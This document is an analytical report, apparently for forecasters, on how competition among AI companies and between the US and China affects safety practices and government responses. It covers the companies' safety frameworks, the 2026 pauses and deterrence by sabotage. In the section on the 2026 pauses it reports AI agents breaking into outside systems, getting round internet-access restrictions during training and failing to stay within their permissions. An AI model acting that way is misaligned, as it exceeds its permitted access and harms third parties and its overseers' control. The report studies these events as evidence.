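Fudenberg and Koh's finding that openness helps seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowing rivals' capabilities usually raises the risk. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to what the others do. Learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut safety, and they have no way to agree on restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating by racing, but only if they can see it. New disclosure rules should therefore help if the companies already have some understanding with each other about pace. Without one, the same rules might speed them all up by showing each company how close its rivals are.

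### How the models mislead

Neither the United States nor China acts as a single decision-maker, as the two players in most of these models do. Roussel and colleagues point out that American politicians face elections every four years, which may lead them to prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest. A president might also want a slowdown when companies do not, or the reverse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model with three companies, in which one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because its rivals slow only part of the way. A forecaster who treats American industry as one player would miss this difference.

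A model with a one-shot choice leaves out the effect of warnings and changes of mind. A serious accident could raise both governments' estimates of *C* in a week, and a broken promise could destroy trust just as fast. Abraham and colleagues' two versions produce opposite results from the same costs and benefits, depending on whether the countries can respond to each other. Roussel and colleagues also end the game when one country wins, although the loser might carry on and cause a catastrophe of its own.

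Players may also fail to make the mathematically recommended choice, so researchers have observed people and language models playing race games, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

The most serious problem is that modellers can choose payoffs that produce the answer they want. If mutual restraint were worth 1.5 instead of 10 in Katzke and Futerman's table, their trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has measured either number. The simplest check is to find the value at which the conclusion changes and ask whether a well-informed critic would put the true value on the other side of it.

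Precise results can hide the same problem. Gan assumes that racing companies would take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes them as scenario judgments, not estimates. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose the racing speed that the example required. The model then calculates that under a common rule the companies would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent, but these results depend on those choices. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, no strength of contest would make the companies race at the assumed speed.

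## Estimating what competition does to safety work in companies

In the game-theoretic models, rivals give up safety to improve their chance of winning. The claim about real companies is that rivalry makes them spend less time and money on safety than they otherwise would. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the same company without its rivals.

It would help to have evidence that a company changed its release dates or tests after a rival's announcement, or loosened a safety rule and cited its rivals as the reason. The public record is best on safety rules, because companies publish them but mostly keep testing schedules and launch decisions private.

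### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level of capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

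Under the section on marginal risk (the risk that one model adds to what already exists) in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It would first have to judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim. The clause covers both development and release, while the summary in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions only release.

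Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause can be defended on the grounds that strict controls at one company prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help from a competitor. But if several companies adopted it, the least careful developer could set the standard for all of them. For example, if safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and a rival released a dangerous model with a score of 3, every company at 8 could drop to 4 and still be more protective than that rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company would judge only its own contribution. If the rival's model creates a 5 percent chance of disaster and four other companies add half a percentage point each, every one of them can call its own share small while the total rises to 7 percent.

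The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expects its rivals' behaviour to affect how strict its safeguards can be, but not that it has lowered any of them. Because OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, a forecaster can ask, for example, whether the company will announce one by the end of 2027.

Not every loosened rule has to do with rivals. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk because, it said, persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Critics also objected to this change, citing the danger of disinformation. Whether or not OpenAI's reason was a good one, it is not evidence that the company was racing its competitors.

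### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such unconditional pledge.

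Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

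This is the clearest case of a company loosening a rule and naming its rivals as the reason, but two things weaken it as evidence. First, Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it was responding to a forecast about its competitors. Second, a company that wants to keep selling its models has a motive to blame rivals, because that sounds better than admitting that a pause would cost it revenue.

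In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with competition. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Government action on safety had also been slow, and some of the protections may be impossible for any company to achieve alone. RAND considers its highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community.

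A company with no rivals would have faced the same ambiguous tests and security problem, but it could have waited for better tests and government help without losing its place. The state of the science made it likely that Anthropic would have to honour its old pledge, and competition had made honouring it a commercial disadvantage.

The new policy replaces the pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. Some apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

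| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
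| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments covers a close competitor with weak protections, the most dangerous case in models of a race. The promise to delay when far ahead fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a comfortable lead makes the leader more careful. But the promise may rarely apply, because the leader among American companies changes so often that clear evidence of having no close competitor would be hard to find. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, and the July 2026 version still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

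The change weakened Anthropic's commitment to stop in future, but it does not show that the company now does less safety work. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it activated in May 2025 against chemical and biological weapons. It has also added public Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a report. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Such an approval would be direct evidence that rivals' behaviour had affected the decision.

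### Testing time and money

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The racing theory predicts shorter reviews, but OpenAI's framework offers another explanation. Reasoning models can gain new abilities with less training than earlier models needed, so the company can release better models more often. It therefore runs automated tests on every model the policy covers. It adds slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model, when its safety advisers want more evidence. It also does them periodically to check that the automated tests work.

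A forecaster has to decide whether to count testing per model or per year. A company that tests two models a year for 60 days each spends 120 days on testing. If it switches to testing six models for 20 days each, the yearly total is the same, but each model gets a third of the time. Twenty days may be enough for a small update, for which OpenAI expects to reuse existing safeguards, but would be too few for a model with a dangerous new ability that testers need 30 days to find.

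More frequent testing isn't always better. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its required comprehensive assessments from three months' worth of improvements made after initial training to six. It said that the shorter interval had forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Someone who only counted tests would record this change as a loss for safety, although it may have been a gain.

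Spending figures can also mislead. Suppose a company raises its safety budget from $50 million to $100 million while its total research budget grows from $1 billion to $4 billion. Safety spending has doubled, but its share has fallen from 5 to 2.5 percent. The share is probably the better measure if more capable models need more safety work, but it could fall for reasons other than competition.

### What outside assessors found

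The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces its summer 2025 grades for existential safety, which cover how well companies are preparing to control AI that could match or exceed people. Anthropic received a D and Google DeepMind a D-minus. The other five companies failed, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, which scored zero.

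The low scores of companies behind the frontier are consistent with followers taking more risk to catch up. A company with less money and fewer safety researchers would also score badly, even under no pressure from rivals, because the institute grades things like published strategies and technical safety research. Chinese companies also face different rules and publish for different readers. A single set of grades cannot separate these causes. Grades collected over time would be more useful, especially if a company's grade fell as its rivals drew closer.

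Coggins and colleagues (2025) assessed OpenAI's framework itself and concluded that it does not guarantee any practices for reducing risk. Their finding is a reason to treat written policies as weak evidence of how much safety work a company does. A company may do more than its policy requires, and a strict-sounding policy may leave its managers free to do very little.

### The pauses of 2026

If competition always overrode caution, no leading company would stop work on its best models. Several did so between July and September 2026.

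OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI then announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

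Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series, and Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

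Incidents best explain the OpenAI and Anthropic pauses, because the pauses followed them within weeks. A bad test result explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI may have taken that result more seriously after a summer of break-ins. Regulation is a weaker explanation because the timing fits the incidents better, though the US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating leading AI companies and that may have made them more careful. Meta's delay is the hardest to judge, since a company whose model was not good enough would also prefer to give safety as the reason.

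These events disprove the claim that no company can slow down alone, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that rivalry leaves less time for safety than a company would otherwise choose. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the previous version. It may have fixed the problem in that time, but it might have taken longer if Anthropic and Google had not been about to release new models.

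### Can competition improve safety?

Competition may even have encouraged some of the caution. A bank that reads about runaway agents can switch to another supplier, so AI companies have a commercial reason to show that their models are under control. Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for competition that gives companies an incentive to improve their safeguards.

The best evidence that companies adopt each other's safety practices concerns written policies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies later added bioweapons filters similar to its own. Anthropic is praising its own policy, but OpenAI's framework partly supports its account. OpenAI notes that two of its safety reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped inform OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to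 track.

Good practice could also spread through hiring, since researchers who care about safety can leave a careless company for a careful one and take their methods with them. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with most of its staff, and hopes that outside reviewers' judgments will influence employees as well as the public. This gives staff grounds to object or leave, but only if a more careful employer is hiring.

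Customers are a more limited source of pressure. They can punish a company whose agent deletes their database, because they suffer the loss themselves. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Competition for customers should therefore improve reliability and data security more than it reduces catastrophic risk.

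The same imitation can also weaken standards. OpenAI published its clause on rivals in April 2025, and ten months later Anthropic made some of its commitments depend on competitors. There is no evidence that Anthropic copied the idea, but each policy makes it easier for the next company to argue that such conditions are normal.

Laws now account for part of the convergence. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic argues that voluntary policies like its own helped inform those laws. If so, the race to the top worked partly by giving legislators something to copy. A forecaster should then expect the race to achieve less where legislators are not interested, and even less for protections that cost too much for companies to adopt voluntarily.

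### What 272 experts think

The largest recent survey on the subject is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

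The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones.

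| Risk | Average severity without new measures (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity but were not among the five risks that the experts most often chose as one of their top three concerns.

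Practical measures cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition by 58 percent, compared with about 44 percent for the other two risks in the table. Saeri and colleagues warn that higher risks can fall further, but the risk from competition started lower and still fell by a larger share, so the experts may consider it easier to reduce. One expert thought developers could ease the competition by forming a mutual insurer, policing each other through it and sharing safety research, since none of them wants an accident that turns the public against AI. That expert was less sure about rivalry between countries.

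These figures do not measure whether competition reduces safety work. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the question already included that effect, and the experts estimated how much harm it might do. They also had different mechanisms in mind. Some wrote about companies releasing products they knew to be dangerous, while another blamed competition for chatbots that say whatever keeps users engaged. Competition for users' attention could continue even if nobody were trying to reach AGI first.

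The panel may also have been unusually worried. Many specialists in AI risk chose to take part because the subject concerns them, and earlier research has found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey is a good reason to include competition in a forecast, but 16.6 percent is not a suitable estimate of its effect.

### Telling a race from haste

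A company may hurry for reasons unrelated to its rivals, and overlooking them is the usual mistake in estimating the effect of competition. Even a monopolist might hurry to earn revenue sooner, satisfy investors or bring a useful product to patients. Better tools can also shorten testing without making it worse.

Release dates that fall close together are especially easy to misread as companies reacting to one another. Suppose a company has three rivals, each of which releases a model every 60 days without regard to anyone else. The chance that a given rival releases a model within a week of the company's own release, before or after, is 15/60, or 25 percent. The chance that at least one of the three does is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 percent. Clusters like the one in November 2026 would therefore be common even if the companies ignored one another.

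A better test would compare companies that face a sudden increase in competition with similar ones that do not. The increase should be unexpected, as when a rival releases a surprisingly strong model, so that the companies have not already changed their plans. The researcher then records how long each company tests its models before and after the increase. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Testing per model before | Testing per model after | Change |
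|---|---|---|---|
| Companies facing the new rival | 40 days | 25 days | −15 days |
| Similar companies not facing it | 40 days | 34 days | −6 days |

Testing became shorter in both groups, perhaps because automated tests improved. The estimated effect of the rival is therefore the difference between the two changes, 9 days, rather than the full 15-day change in the first row.

This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new rival. Frontier companies that do not compete with each other are also hard to find. One solution is to compare products within a company. If a rival releases a surprisingly good coding model, a researcher can check whether the company shortens tests of its own coding model but not of its biology model. But managers might move testers from one model to the other, which would exaggerate the difference.

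Days of testing are an incomplete measure, because a company could keep the same schedule but do fewer expert reviews, or release a system despite a worse result. The most convincing evidence would be a testing plan the company wrote before its rival's announcement, together with a record of what it then did and why. Outsiders rarely see such records, although investigators or courts might obtain them after an accident.

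If rivalry shortens testing, companies should also test for longer when a competitor falls behind. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is an unreliable check of this, because the incidents that led to it may have alarmed Anthropic and Google too. If they tested for longer, the reason could be fear of an accident rather than reduced competition. A delay unrelated to safety would be more informative. Zhipu has postponed releases because it lacks chips, and if DeepSeek and Moonshot then tested their own models for longer, reduced competition would be a likely reason.

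## Forecasting how governments respond to a close contest

Governments watch the same contest as companies do, but they can also block trade, take over companies and go to war. Analysts who forecast these responses usually start from the security dilemma, in which one state's precaution looks like a threat to another.

### The security dilemma and a narrow lead

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in a 1978 article that when a state cannot tell whether its rival's new capability is for defence or attack, it assumes the worst and builds up its own. The rival then does the same. Eventually one of them may decide that fighting now is safer than facing a stronger enemy later.

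*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies such ideas to AI in five papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps uses the example of 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AI to make the dilemma worse because states can count missiles, but AI progress consists largely of data, code and private computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. Companies also follow their own timetables, so a foreign government could mistake a commercial decision for a strategic one.

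US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave an example of the dilemma on 20 November 2026, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Washington regards keeping that lead as a precaution, but officials in Beijing could reasonably take it as a plan to keep China permanently weaker.

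A narrow lead makes the problem worse because a single strong model or a successful theft might reverse it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Donald Trump's confidence in the US lead gives him more room to approve such talks. These are two analysts' judgments, but they fit the models in which a leader with a comfortable lead is more cautious.

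Uncertainty has a similar effect. As a hypothetical example, suppose the best public American models are six months ahead of China's, and neither government knows what the other country's companies have yet to release. Chinese planners preparing for the worst might assume they are twelve months behind, while American planners doing the same might assume they are only three months ahead. Each government would then plan as if its own side were weaker than it probably is, and both would have a reason to hurry.

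### Six responses and their warning signs

Export controls are the response supported by the most evidence. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress had forecast that renting would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

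If Washington closed both channels completely and China could not replace the chips, China would lose about 40 percent of that compute. Under the institute's rule that each halving is worth 3.25 months, the American lead would grow by

3.25 × log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 2.4 months

before any allowance for distillation. A gain of about ten weeks for one side would therefore cost the other two fifths of its advanced compute, which helps to explain why Beijing might see the rules as an attack and Washington might see them as modest.

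The narrow lead was only one cause of the new rules, and a forecaster who watched only the benchmarks would have missed the others. The Republican Party's defeat in the midterm elections and spying allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive had both strengthened the officials and politicians who wanted to be tougher on China.

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons, to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban was widely seen as retaliation for American chip controls. China later suspended it as part of a trade truce. In November 2026 the Commerce Ministry objected that the new chip rules broke the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, yet on 24 November it extended the suspension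 until 27 January 2027. A forecast of automatic retaliation would have been wrong, at least that month. The Straits Times suggests that Xi Jinping wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027, and a researcher at the ministry said that China still had many options.

Subsidies and faster permits are less hostile responses, which governments use when they think they lack power stations or chip factories. The US action plan of 2025 treats China's growing electricity grid as a reason to build, and China supports its companies through state guidance funds. Governments also subsidise industry to create jobs, so a new subsidy is weak evidence of a race unless officials cite the rival to justify it.

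Governments have more reason to tighten control of companies whose models matter to national security. Segal warns that the companies understand the technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could surprise a government. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk shows that officials will pressure a leading company, but that dispute was not about China's progress. A takeover would also be expensive. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may exceed nearly every country's military research budget. Contracts and pressure are therefore more likely than nationalisation in the near term.

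A follower could also steal a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It would then have the model without paying to train it, though it would still need chips to run it. The public evidence is mostly about the opportunity for theft created by the companies' weak security. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, shows that Chinese companies want American models' capabilities, but it doesn't involve copying the weights.

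Sabotage means damaging a rival's training run, software or data centres. A government could mistake an accident for sabotage, because AI agents have already broken into outside systems on their own, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November that if OpenAI's agents got into Chinese infrastructure, or Chinese agents into American infrastructure, it would be unclear how either government would convince the other that no attack was under way.

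In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq pursued a bomb in secret. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both have them. A preventive war over AI should get a low probability in the near term, although it would be the worst of these outcomes.

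| Response | Evidence in November 2026 | Signs that it is coming or growing |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | In force and tightening | Penalties for renting chips to Chinese companies; China lets its mineral suspension lapse |
| Subsidy and permits | Official policy in both countries | Public money for training compute; emergency approval of power stations |
| Control of companies | Pressure on Anthropic | Security clearances for researchers; officials who must approve releases |
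| Theft of weights | Weak security at leading companies | Indictments; a rival model too strong for its maker's compute |
| Sabotage | Accidental break-ins by AI agents | Unexplained failures in training; official threats against a named project |
| Preventive war | Historical cases only | Public ultimatums about AI projects; military preparations near data centres or chip factories |

### Deterrence by sabotage

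In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence in which states keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any rival project that aims at sole dominance through AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

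A state would start with espionage and covert interference in a rival's AI training. If the rival persisted, the state would move on to open cyberattacks against the rival's data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because sabotage is relatively easy, Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep this situation stable, they advise governments to make clear how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

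A nuclear power deters attacks by threatening to retaliate, but under MAIM a state threatens to strike a rival that has attacked nobody, because of what the rival's AI project might become. The threatening state therefore has to recognise a dangerous project in time, be able to stop it, and convince the rival that it would.

Huge data centres are hard to hide, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but a rival could see one without knowing what its owner was doing there. AI systems that had begun to do AI research by themselves would look much like ordinary computing from outside, and an algorithmic breakthrough might not be visible at all. Spies could fill some of the gaps, but their success would depend partly on weak security at the companies. A government that protected its companies better against theft would therefore also make its rival less sure of what those companies were building, and might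 remove the evidence the rival needs to stay calm.

A missile can easily destroy a data centre, but that may not stop the project for long, because the company may have copies of the weights elsewhere and could resume training on other chips. The saboteur might gain a few weeks and then have to strike again. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, lists hardened buildings, concealment and greater resilience as ways to make an attack look futile, and each would also weaken MAIM. A supporter of MAIM could answer that even a short delay leaves time for negotiation, and that hardening or dispersing enough data centres would take years.

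A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because the country might respond in kind. In the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not change this. He expects that it will not give a country a reliable way to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a strike in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

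If Fearon is right, countries also have less motive for sabotage, since a country that keeps its nuclear deterrent is less desperate to stop a rival's AGI. But leaders act on what they believe, and Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

Threats of covert sabotage are more believable than threats of open attack because sabotage is less likely to start a war. But sabotage is a poor way to send a message, since the target may not know who did it or may blame a software fault for a ruined training run. Mueller points out that threats of punishment lose their force when nobody can identify the attacker. Deniable attacks could therefore become common without deterring anyone.

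A rough calculation shows how demanding the three conditions are together. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a rival sees the project in time, a 70 percent chance that it then decides to act, and a 70 percent chance that its sabotage works. The project faces about a 34 percent chance of being stopped. If an undisturbed project is worth *G* to its owner and a sabotaged one costs *L*, the threat deters only when

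0.34*L* > 0.66*G*

so the loss has to be about 1.9 times the prize. A delay of a few months would rarely cost that much, at least for a government that expects AGI to bring dominance. Retaliation and war would, but those are the threats that are hardest to believe. A forecaster should therefore give separate probabilities to covert sabotage and to a stable system of deterrence, and the probability of sabotage should be higher.

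### Whether the danger comes before AGI or from the race

Kreps and her colleagues disagree about what governments should fear. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She would shorten that period by moving quickly and openly. AGI might then make crises less dangerous, because governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction.

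Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the speed itself is the danger. He writes that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will grow as governments use AI for national security. He wants strict safety and security standards that countries can verify.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so she worries about decades of guesswork. Brundage expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, which leaves governments little time to prepare. Someone who accepts his dates has less reason to favor speeding up to escape the ambiguous period.

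Kreps' proposal is weakest in its reliance on openness. She assumes that governments and leading companies can follow each other's progress through published test results, the scale of training and similar signals. But she also admits that an open state could lose ground to a secretive one, and that China might prefer secrecy. A race makes secrecy more tempting. Faster development without openness would lead to both the uncertainty Kreps fears and the haste that concerns Brundage.

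Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups, who could use AGI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons or to undermine trust within a society. He thinks two governments that concentrate on each other may neglect this shared threat. To help distinguish military from civilian AI, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require visible differences, such as separate hardware or watermarks that inspectors can check. This would address the source of the security dilemma, but the members would have to trust that nobody kept an unmarked system.

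Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, is an alternative to winning the race or slowing it down. They would make the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less, and develop ways to counter an opponent's rapidly improving AI-enabled forces. They took inspiration from developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Submarines, for example, could survive a surprise attack, so neither superpower had to launch its missiles first for fear of losing them.

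MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable so that each side can stop the other, whereas Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy requires them to withstand an attack. Rideout has the advantage that a government can begin it alone, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much power it will bring. But it is still subject to the security dilemma, because Chinese officials might see well-protected American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance that nobody could interrupt. Resilience against China would also do little to stop an American system from escaping its developers' control.

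### Official policy in late 2026

Washington and Beijing both want to keep developing AI quickly while talking about its dangers. The White House created a force on superintelligence in October 2026. The name does not mean that the government expects AI far beyond human ability, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. Giving the force a budget, or authority over AI companies, would be better evidence of a change in policy.

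At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He opposes international regulation and anything else that would stifle the technology. China's foreign ministry has also rejected American companies' calls to slow down and warned against spreading panic, Phoenix News reported in *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee for AI strategy, gave an expert opinion that matches the ministry's position. He would restrict only systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals, according to Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*.

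The Chinese and US governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November.

The channel could ease the security dilemma by letting one government tell the other that a break-in was an accident, but that depends on details the two sides still had to settle. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which ones to pass on. Chinese negotiators wanted to discuss common definitions of serious risk and deadlines for reporting, according to 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from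 a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected to exchange testing methods.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. Bessent also described it inconsistently, first referring to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions. The second wording might allow a drone to choose a target by itself. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

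It is unconfirmed whether the formal exchange due in November took place. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might satisfy a loosely worded forecast that the two countries would "discuss AI" by the end of November, but not one that required a second session of the dialogue led by Bessent and He. The next tests of the relationship are the leaders' meeting at the G20 in Miami in December and the end of the trade truce on 10 January 2027.

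## Building scenarios with competition as a driver

The size of the lead, the companies' caution and the governments' responses all affect one another, so an analyst who forecasts them separately can make inconsistent predictions. Scenarios help because the analyst chooses the critical uncertainties, which are both important and hard to predict, and works out which outcomes could occur in the same future. Competition can be one of those uncertainties, the theme of one scenario among several, or the driver of nearly every event.

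### How the British government got from 32 futures to five

The UK Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. It worked quickly, because ministers wanted material for the AI Safety Summit that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes four stages:

1. Staff and outside experts listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and the geopolitical context.
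2. For each uncertainty they wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. In the geopolitical case, countries either share resources and align their rules, or withhold resources and pull their rules in different directions amid more conflict.
3. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that they found most diverse and interesting.
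4. The team turned the five into full stories, restoring the detail that the two-way choices had removed.

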